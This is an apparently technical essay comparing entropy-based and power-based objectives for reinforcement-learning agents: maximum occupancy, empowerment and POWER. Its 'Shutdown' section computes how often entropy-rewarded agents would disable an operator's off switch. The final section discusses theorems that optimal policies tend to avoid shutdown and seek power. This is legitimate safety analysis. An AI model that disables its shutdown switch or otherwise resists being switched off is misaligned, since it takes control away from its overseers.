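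*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) extends the principle to agents that cannot observe everything. The agent lives in a grid of 25 cells with two possible food sources in opposite corners, and it can check a source only by standing on it. It keeps a belief about how likely each source is to have food, and chooses its actions based on its position, energy and beliefs. The reward is still action entropy alone. When the agent had more than 15 of a possible 30 units of energy, it acted quite randomly and often moved between the two sources, but when it had less, it headed for food.

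The maximum-occupancy agent was compared with one based on active inference, a theory in which agents seek preferred states and informative observations. At one setting, the two agents had similar policy entropy and comparable lifespans. The maximum-occupancy agent travelled between the food sources 13.3 times per thousand steps, compared with 3.8 for the active-inference agent, and spent 26% of its time on a food source, compared with 41%. Agents with similar action entropy and comparable lifespans can therefore have quite different patterns of state visits.

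### What happens after death

The active-inference agent's behaviour depended heavily on the penalty for death. With a penalty of zero, many versions of the agent preferred starvation to a full energy store. A penalty of 1,382, the value consistent with the agent's stated preferences, made it live much longer but confined it to a smaller part of the grid. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote used a penalty of 100, at which the agent survived and explored. The results of their comparison therefore depend partly on this choice.

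The maximum occupancy principle does not need a separate penalty for death, because a dead agent with one action and no random transitions receives zero reward. Kiefer objects that this is plausible only in simple models. In a physical system, death dissolves the boundary between the agent and its environment, and entropy rises. Death should then attract an agent that maximizes entropy, unless its model already separates the agent from everything else.

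How much this objection matters depends on β. An agent with nine actions and deterministic transitions earns at most log 9, or about 2.2, per step while alive. If its remains moved at random among m equally likely states after death, the reward would be β log m per step. With β = 1, death would yield more reward once m exceeded nine. With β = 0.3, m would have to exceed about 1,500. With β = 0, disorder after death adds no reward, so the agent still avoids dying. But the model then counts only actions, which already separates the agent from its environment in the way Kiefer has in mind.

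### Entropy relative to a default policy

An agent has no preference for states with many actions if its bonus is closeness to a uniform default policy, or H(A|s) − log k with k available actions. It also has no reason to stay alive, because a dead agent with one action earns zero, the most a live agent can earn. In the four-room grid, the agent with this objective acted as a random walker and died very quickly.

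A different default can restore the survival incentive. If the default always spreads its probability evenly over nine actions, even for a dead agent that has only one, the bonus becomes H(A|s) − log 9, and a dead agent receives about −2.2 per step forever. This bonus is ordinary action entropy minus the same constant in every state, so the best policy is unchanged. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues acknowledge this equivalence but find it hard to justify a default that includes impossible actions.

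The equivalence also requires the penalty to continue after death. If the programmer uses the nine-action default but sets the value after death to zero, the incentive reverses, and the agent can only gain by dying. No live state offers more than zero, and a live agent in a corner with four actions earns at most log 4 − log 9, or −0.81.

An agent with the usual uniform default is no longer indifferent to endings when it has a task. In the five-state chain, an agent acting at random loses only the 0.05 step penalty, which adds up to about 5 over an indefinite stay at γ = 0.99. Going right reliably adds a penalty of 0.2 × log 10, or 0.46, per step, so the total penalty for finishing is about 2. Finishing is therefore better, whereas with ordinary action entropy the agent gained about 9 by staying. The agent's choice changes because the two bonuses differ by a constant at each step before the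 end.

### An absorbing state as one more place to visit

State-visitation entropy has no built-in preference for being alive. If the visitation distribution includes the absorbing state, that state counts like any other, and an agent that never enters it leaves one state unvisited. Let w be the share of time in the absorbing state and H_live the entropy of the visits among the live states. Then

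H(S) = h(w) + (1 − w)H_live,

where h(w) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability w. If H_live does not depend on w, the entropy is highest at w = 1/(1 + exp(H_live)). With 99 live states visited equally often, the best share is 1%.

Over a fixed horizon of 100 steps, an agent could reach this share by visiting each of the 99 live states once and entering the absorbing state on the last step. It could come close to the same averaged distribution by entering the absorbing state almost immediately in 1% of runs and cycling through only the live states in the rest. Single-run entropy would then be close to zero in the runs that end early and almost as high as under the first policy in the others. However, if the agent has any fixed chance of entering the absorbing state from a state it keeps returning to, it eventually gets stuck and its long-run entropy is zero. A memoryless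 agent that maximizes long-run entropy must therefore avoid the absorbing state.

During training, agents often receive a bonus of −log d(s) at each live step and nothing after the episode ends. With a finite set of states, this bonus is never negative, so it gives the agent a reason to prolong the episode, as action entropy does. Yu and colleagues point out that any intrinsic reward (one the agent computes for itself) can cause inflation in tasks that end. If the programmer instead computes the visitation distribution from live steps only, a longer episode raises the entropy only if it makes the visits more even.

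### Shutdown

These experiments model death by starvation or a fall, not an operator who switches off an AI system. The same equations apply, by extension, if shutdown is an absorbing state with a single action. Take an agent with one live state, four ordinary actions that leave it there, and a fifth that switches it off permanently. For action entropy, the soft Bellman equation is

V = log(4 exp(γV) + 1),

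and the agent switches itself off with probability exp(−V) at each step. The table compares this with the two other objectives. For state-visitation entropy, it uses the discounted distribution over both states and a policy that applies the same probability at every step.

| Objective | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action entropy | 5.6% | 0.0001% | under 10⁻⁵⁸% |
| Closeness to the uniform policy | 20% | 20% | 20% |
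| State-visitation entropy | 100% | 11% | 1% |

The state-visitation objective is highest when the agent spends half of its discounted time switched off, so the agent waits longer before switching itself off when γ is higher. With the action-entropy objective, the agent almost never switches itself off unless γ is low.

An operator can also control the switch. Suppose an agent with four actions faces a 1% chance of shutdown at each step, and one of the actions immediately and permanently disables the switch. With γ = 0.99, acting at random is worth 139 once the switch is disabled and 70 if the agent can never disable it. Under the soft Bellman equation, the agent chooses to disable the switch about 81% of the time at each step, compared with 25% for a random choice. The probability is not closer to 1 because the agent can still disable the switch at the next step, and a short delay adds little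 risk.

This conclusion depends on how the programmer models shutdown, rewards entropy, and records interruptions during training. An agent that pauses and later resumes with all its actions available loses only the entropy reward it would have earned during the pause. Yu and colleagues explain that when an episode stops at a time limit the agent cannot observe, the critic should still count the value of the steps that would have followed. If training treats shutdown the same way, the agent does not learn that shutdown reduces its return.

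The incentive also disappears if the algorithm uses entropy only in the actor's update, as SACLite does, because the agent then gets no reward for future randomness. It reverses if the entropy is negative. A task reward can outweigh it in either direction, and a positive reward for each step the agent stays active creates the same incentive without any entropy. The agent can act on the incentive only if one of its actions affects the chance of shutdown and it has learned of that effect through training or from its model of the environment.

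## What each entropy says about the options an agent keeps

Both entropies describe what an agent does under one policy, whereas its options are what it could still do from its current state under any policy. An agent on the fixed tour of the four-by-four grid has zero action entropy, and one that moves back and forth between two cells of that grid has only one bit of state-visitation entropy, but either could leave its route at any step and go to any cell. Options depend on the state and the environment, so a deterministic agent can keep all of them. Researchers often describe agents that act at random, as well as agents that resist shutdown, as keeping their options open.

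The simplest measure of options is the number of states the agent can still reach. It counts a state even if the agent could get there only by luck. Two other measures, empowerment and POWER, also account for how much control the agent has over where it ends up.

### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. In the form that Kiefer gives, it is

empowerment = max I(A₁…Aₙ; O),

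where O is what the agent observes after n actions. The maximum runs over all probability distributions on sequences of n actions. The mutual information I is high only if the actions can produce many different observations and produce them reliably. If transitions are deterministic and the agent observes its state, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states it can reach in exactly n steps. It is zero in an absorbing state. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, a 2025 paper, therefore treats high empowerment as a sign that an agent can avoid death, and notes that short and long horizons generally lead to different actions.

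The action distribution in the definition of empowerment is hypothetical. The agent calculates how it could affect the world without actually having to do so, according to earlier work quoted in *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024). An agent can therefore maximize empowerment without acting randomly. The empowerment-maximizing agent in Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's grid with two possible food sources had a deterministic policy.

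The agent's actual choices also carry information about the next state. By the identity from an earlier section, this information equals the action entropy minus the uncertainty about the action once the next state is known. It also equals the next-state entropy minus the noise. With finite sets of states and actions, neither subtracted term can be negative, so in any state

information from actual choices ≤ action entropy,

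information from actual choices ≤ next-state entropy.

Each entropy is only an upper limit on this information. One-step empowerment is the maximum of this information over all choices of action probabilities, so it can be higher or lower than the entropies of the agent's current policy.

Two example rooms show how much the entropies can overstate the agent's influence. Both have 100 buttons. The buttons in the first room do nothing, while each button in the second sends the agent to one of 100 other rooms at random, so the choice of button makes no difference in either room. The table compares these rooms, in bits, with a room that has four doors to four different rooms.

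| Room and policy | Action entropy | Next-state entropy | Information from actual choices | One-step empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 useless buttons, random choice | 6.64 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 random transporters, random choice | 6.64 | 6.64 | 0 | 0 |
| Four doors, random choice | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Four doors, always the same door | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In the transporter room, both entropies are high even though the agent has no influence. The agent that always uses the same door has zero entropy of both kinds but still has full empowerment.

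Baram and colleagues prove that action entropy equals next-state entropy in deterministic environments without redundant actions. Both then equal the information that the agent's action gives about the next state, and the uniform policy attains the one-step empowerment. Even a little noise can make both entropies exceed this information. In the earlier example of an agent that slips one time in ten, the uniform policy has one bit of each entropy, but empowerment is only 0.53 bits.

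### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. A goal is a reward function R that gives each state a number, and V*(s) is the highest discounted return that any policy can earn from state s under that reward function. POWER is an average over a chosen distribution of reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[ V*(s) − R(s) ].

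The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over the state it is already in. The factor in front turns the discounted sum into an average reward per step.

Suppose the reward of each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1. In an absorbing state, the agent gets the same reward forever, so POWER is 1/2. If the agent can instead move to any of n states and stay there, it picks the best one, and POWER is n/(n + 1), which is 2/3 for two states and 0.99 for 100. In a building where every button in every room sends the agent to a random room, POWER is 1/2 again, although the agent keeps visiting every room.

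POWER also includes the agent's ability to react, which empowerment leaves out because it is computed over action sequences fixed in advance. Suppose a coin flip puts the agent in one of two rooms. In the first, button 1 leads to a permanent state X and button 2 to a permanent state Y. In the second, the buttons are swapped. An agent that sees which room it is in can always reach the state it wants, and POWER approaches 2/3 as γ approaches 1. But any action sequence fixed before the coin flip is equally likely to lead to X or Y, so two-step empowerment is zero.

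Turner and colleagues raise two other objections to empowerment. In one small environment, empowerment depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even, so it has no long-run limit. They also show two environments with equal empowerment at every horizon, even though only one lets the agent choose an intermediate state and a later state independently.

POWER has a comparable weakness, since its value depends on the chosen distribution of rewards. If only the absorbing state ever carries a reward, that state has the highest POWER. The definition also assumes an optimal policy. Turner and colleagues point out that although some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, it would be odd to say a person has the power to win the lottery.

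### Where the claims about entropy come from

In a physical theory published in 2013, Wissner-Gross and Freer proposed that intelligent behaviour can arise from "causal entropic forces", which push a system toward states whose possible future paths have high entropy. *Resilience as pathway diversity* (2019) describes this path entropy as the diversity of the paths accessible from a state within a given time, and applies it to a model of a poverty trap. The paper calls the claim about intelligent agents controversial and uses the measure only for description.

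Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, replied that in discrete time the proposed force is zero in the systems that Wissner-Gross and Freer studied. Path entropy is the sum of the average entropies of the individual steps. Each step in these systems is a predictable movement plus Gaussian noise, so its entropy depends only on the noise. If the noise is the same in every state, all starting points have the same path entropy, and no state attracts the system. A particle in the corner of a box, for example, has the same path entropy as one in the middle. The uniform policy's total action entropy is also the same from every starting state if every state offers the same number of actions.

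Kappen names some exceptions. Absorbing walls can make path entropy depend on the starting point, but the original examples had elastic walls. The argument may also fail if part of the system is hidden, which might explain the results for a tool puzzle and a cooperation task but not for the particle in a box or a balancing pole. In continuous time, path entropy diverges and must be replaced by entropy relative to a reference process, which Wissner-Gross and Freer did not specify. Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013): Causal Entropic Forces*, calls the claim that adaptive behaviour maximizes the diversity of accessible paths "only partially true".

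*The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) interprets the principle as an assumption about an observer's knowledge. The observer is as uncertain as possible about which path an agent will take, and so expects more agents to enter branches with more final options. This predicts where agents go without requiring them to preserve their options.

Kiefer connects the theory to empowerment, which he says can be read as keeping options open. (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv titled a 2008 paper "Keep Your Options Open".) According to earlier work he cites, a generalized form of empowerment with actions only at the first step corresponds to a controlled version of causal entropic forcing. Unlike path entropy alone, that version measures the agent's influence on its future.

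The tutorial *Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning and the Soft Actor-Critic Algorithm* (2026) makes a related claim about actions, stating that maximum-entropy training commits to good actions "while preserving alternatives". *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies this idea by using maximum-entropy training to find as many near-optimal actions as possible for an important subtask, so that more actions remain available for less important subtasks.

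Policy action entropy concerns the agent's choice among actions in its present state. Suppose two doors lead to equally good rooms that the agent can never leave. A policy trained by SAC gives each door probability 1/2, but once the agent goes through one door, it can no longer choose the other.

Eysenbach and Levine prove a more limited benefit in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*. Maximum-entropy training maximizes a lower bound on a robust objective, so it can produce policies that withstand some disturbances to the environment's dynamics or the reward. An agent that has learned to use both doors may cope better if someone locks one of them before it arrives, but it still cannot come back after going through the other.

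### Random policies

A random policy does not preserve options if some of its choices are irreversible. If one of four actions in every state leads to an absorbing state, the uniform policy has two bits of action entropy until the agent is absorbed, but only 5.6% of runs avoid absorption for ten steps. The random walker in the four-room grid starved for a similar reason.

An agent that acts at random also makes no use of the options it still has. Turner and colleagues extend POWER to imperfect agents by replacing the optimal policy with the best policy the agent knows for each reward function. In their example, an agent can end up in any of five absorbing states, but reaching two of them requires finding one action among an astronomically large number. A random agent behaves the same way whatever the reward function is, so with rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, its POWER is 1/2, the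 same as in an absorbing state. Its POWER rises to 3/4 when it learns to reach three of the five states at will, and to 5/6 when it can reach all five.

An agent that gets a reward for future action entropy does plan to keep choices available. With deterministic transitions and no discounting, its highest possible total over T steps is the logarithm of the number of action sequences available to it. Its T-step empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states in which those sequences end. At least one sequence leads to each of these states, so

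T-step empowerment ≤ highest total action entropy over T steps.

The two are equal only if no two sequences end in the same state, as in a tree. If the total is low, the agent therefore has few options, but a high total doesn't mean it has many. On a large grid with four directions, ten moves give about a million sequences, or 20 bits, but these end in only 121 cells, or 6.92 bits. For an agent locked in the room with 100 useless buttons, ten steps give 66.4 bits of action entropy and a single end state. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* shows the same flaw in a toy problem, where SAC preferred a bad state in which every action had the same result.

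If the agent can always get from any state to any other, no policy can make a state unreachable, so a random policy's randomness is not what keeps states reachable. POWER also varies little in such environments when γ is high. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can each reach the other with certainty in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ.

When some steps are irreversible, rewarding future action entropy can preserve an agent's options if the reward counts distinct outcomes. This requires that different action sequences lead to different states and that noise does not make their effects indistinguishable. Even then, a purely random policy is not safe, because it is as likely to choose an irreversible action as any other.

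### Wide coverage

Maximizing state-visitation entropy can lead an agent to give up almost all its options, even though this entropy depends on where the agent goes and so seems a better guide to options than action entropy. Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors and can never return to the start. The first door leads to a hallway with 1,000 rooms, where the agent has to enter one room and stay there forever. The second leads to 100 rooms, where at every step the agent can stay in its room or move directly to any other.

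Let p be the probability of taking the first door, and h(p) the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. If the agent spreads its visits evenly behind each door, the long-run entropy of the averaged visits is

H = h(p) + p log 1000 + (1 − p) log 100.

The entropy of the averaged visits is highest when p = 1000/1100, or 10/11, which spreads the visits evenly over all 1,100 rooms and gives 10.10 bits. But in ten runs out of eleven the agent ends up in a room it can never leave, so the average single-run entropy is only 0.60 bits. An agent that maximizes single-run entropy always takes the second door and reaches 6.64 bits in every run.

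The table compares these agents with others. The action-entropy results use the soft Bellman equation with γ = 0.9.

| Objective | Probability of taking the first door |
|---|---|
| Long-run entropy of averaged visits | 91% |
| Long-run single-run entropy | 0% |
| Action entropy, with one action in each permanent room | under 10⁻¹³% |
| Action entropy, with 200 useless buttons in each permanent room | 99.95% |
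| Long-run reward, with an independent random reward for each room | 91% |

Action entropy favours the reversible region when each permanent room has only one action. If each permanent room has 200 useless buttons, the agent almost always enters one, even though it can never leave, because each step there earns log 200 instead of the log 100 in the reversible region.

The last row describes a deterministic agent that knows its reward function and goes to the best room, which is behind the first door for ten out of eleven reward functions. For any one reward function, this agent needs only one room, whereas the agent that maximizes averaged entropy spreads its runs over all of them.

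The example also shows that "keeping options open" can mean having many destinations to choose from or being able to change the choice later. With random rewards, POWER is higher in the hallway (0.999) than in the reversible region (0.990) because the first door leads to more destinations. One step later, the agent is in a permanent room and POWER has fallen to 0.5. It could keep all 1,000 options only if it were able to wait in the hallway and never choose one. The second door leads to fewer destinations, but the agent can move between them repeatedly. An agent rewarded for one-step empowerment at each step would take the second door if γ is above 1/3, because the reward is 9.97 bits once in the hallway and 6.64 bits at every step in the reversible region.

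The three-state environment of Viteri and colleagues, where an agent that maximizes state-visitation entropy skips an informative first action, involves a different kind of loss. The informative action is a test that leads to one of two absorbing states, depending on an unknown fact about the environment. The alternative leads to either state with equal probability. If the agent takes the test with probability p, its discounted state-visitation entropy is

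h(γ) + γh((1 + p)/2).

This is highest at p = 0. With γ = 0.9, it is 0.47 bits if the agent always tests and 1.37 bits if it always moves at random. An agent that skips the test loses information, but it loses no more reachable states than an agent that tests, because both get stuck.

In a related five-state example, Viteri and colleagues find that an agent following the maximum occupancy principle, with equal weights on action and transition entropy, chooses the informative action only one time in three. It favors the alternative because that action's random outcome adds entropy.

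Rewarding empowerment does not necessarily solve the problem. Viteri and colleagues describe a machine with a display and an alarm that may ring once or never. The agent's first action permanently sets the machine to one of two modes, inspection or play. Inspection mode reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then turns off the display. Play mode keeps the display on and lets the agent choose between two groups of symbols on it. Observations alternate between the display and the alarm. Empowerment is one bit when the display is on and the last observation in the action sequence comes from it, and zero otherwise.

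If the agent inspects with probability s, its long-run average empowerment is (1 − s)/2 bits per step. Every policy that maximizes this average, or the discounted total for any γ between 0 and 1, therefore skips inspection. The agent keeps control over a display that carries no information about the alarm, because empowerment measures how much influence the agent has, not whether that influence is useful.

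Coverage is better evidence of preserved options if it occurs within a single, indefinitely long run. In a finite environment, an agent that keeps returning to the same states must be able to get from each of them to all the others. If the long-run state-visitation entropy of a single run is H bits, then at least 2^H states remain reachable, so 6.64 bits means at least 100 states. An agent with low entropy may also have many reachable states, because it may stay in one room by choice.

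In a short run, an agent can visit many states without being able to return to them. An agent that walks through a one-way corridor of 100 rooms in 100 steps also has a single-run entropy of 6.64 bits, but it finishes at a dead end. Even in a long run, coverage does not imply control, because random transporters can take an agent through every room in an order it cannot influence. We can infer useful options from coverage only if we know that the agent can return to the states it visited and that its actions determine where it goes.

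### Agents without an entropy bonus

Turner and colleagues prove that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, even without an entropy term. They consider only deterministic policies, so the agents in their theorems have zero action entropy.

"Most" here means most of the reward functions that can be made by rearranging one function's rewards among the states. For example, suppose an agent that cares only about long-run reward can take a left door to one room or a right door to a choice of two, and it stays forever in the room it enters. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three rooms in six ways. The right door is better in the four that put the 3 behind it.

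The general proof uses the same kind of swap. If the possibilities on the right contain a copy of those on the left, exchanging the rewards of the matching states turns every case where left is better into one where right is better, so right is better in at least as many cases. Turner and colleagues conclude, for example, that optimal policies for a robot in a room with a vase tend not to break the vase immediately, because breaking it would leave fewer options.

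The theory also implies that policies that maximize long-run average reward tend to avoid shutdown, if shutdown is an absorbing state and the agent can stay indefinitely in several other states. If there are 99 other such states and each state's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, shutdown is the best outcome for only 1% of reward functions. In Turner and colleagues' Pac-Man example, death leads to one "game over" state, while survival leaves thousands of long-run outcomes available. Once the agent reaches its preferred state and stays there, its action entropy and long-run state-visitation entropy are both zero.

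An agent without an entropy bonus can therefore still have an incentive to preserve options, though particular agents may not. With γ = 0, only the next state's reward matters, so if rewards are independent and come from the same distribution, actions that lead to different next states are equally likely to be best. If the agent can reverse every step, it loses no options by acting. And if shutdown has the highest reward, the agent has a reason to seek it.

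An action that leads to more POWER is not always better for most goals. Turner and colleagues construct an environment where one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3. The first action keeps more final states available, but it is a less direct route for most goals. With random rewards, it is optimal for only a third of reward functions, while the second action is optimal for two thirds.

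The theorems compare numbers of reward functions, which is weaker evidence about a particular trained agent. Designers do not assign rewards to states at random, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some reward functions are more likely than others. Their results cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent fully observes, while learned policies are rarely optimal and many real tasks are only partly observable. Turner and colleagues also say they have not proved that superintelligent AI agents will seek power. But the results do show that the task reward can give an agent an incentive to avoid shutdown, so removing the entropy reward from training, as SACLite does, removes only one possible incentive.
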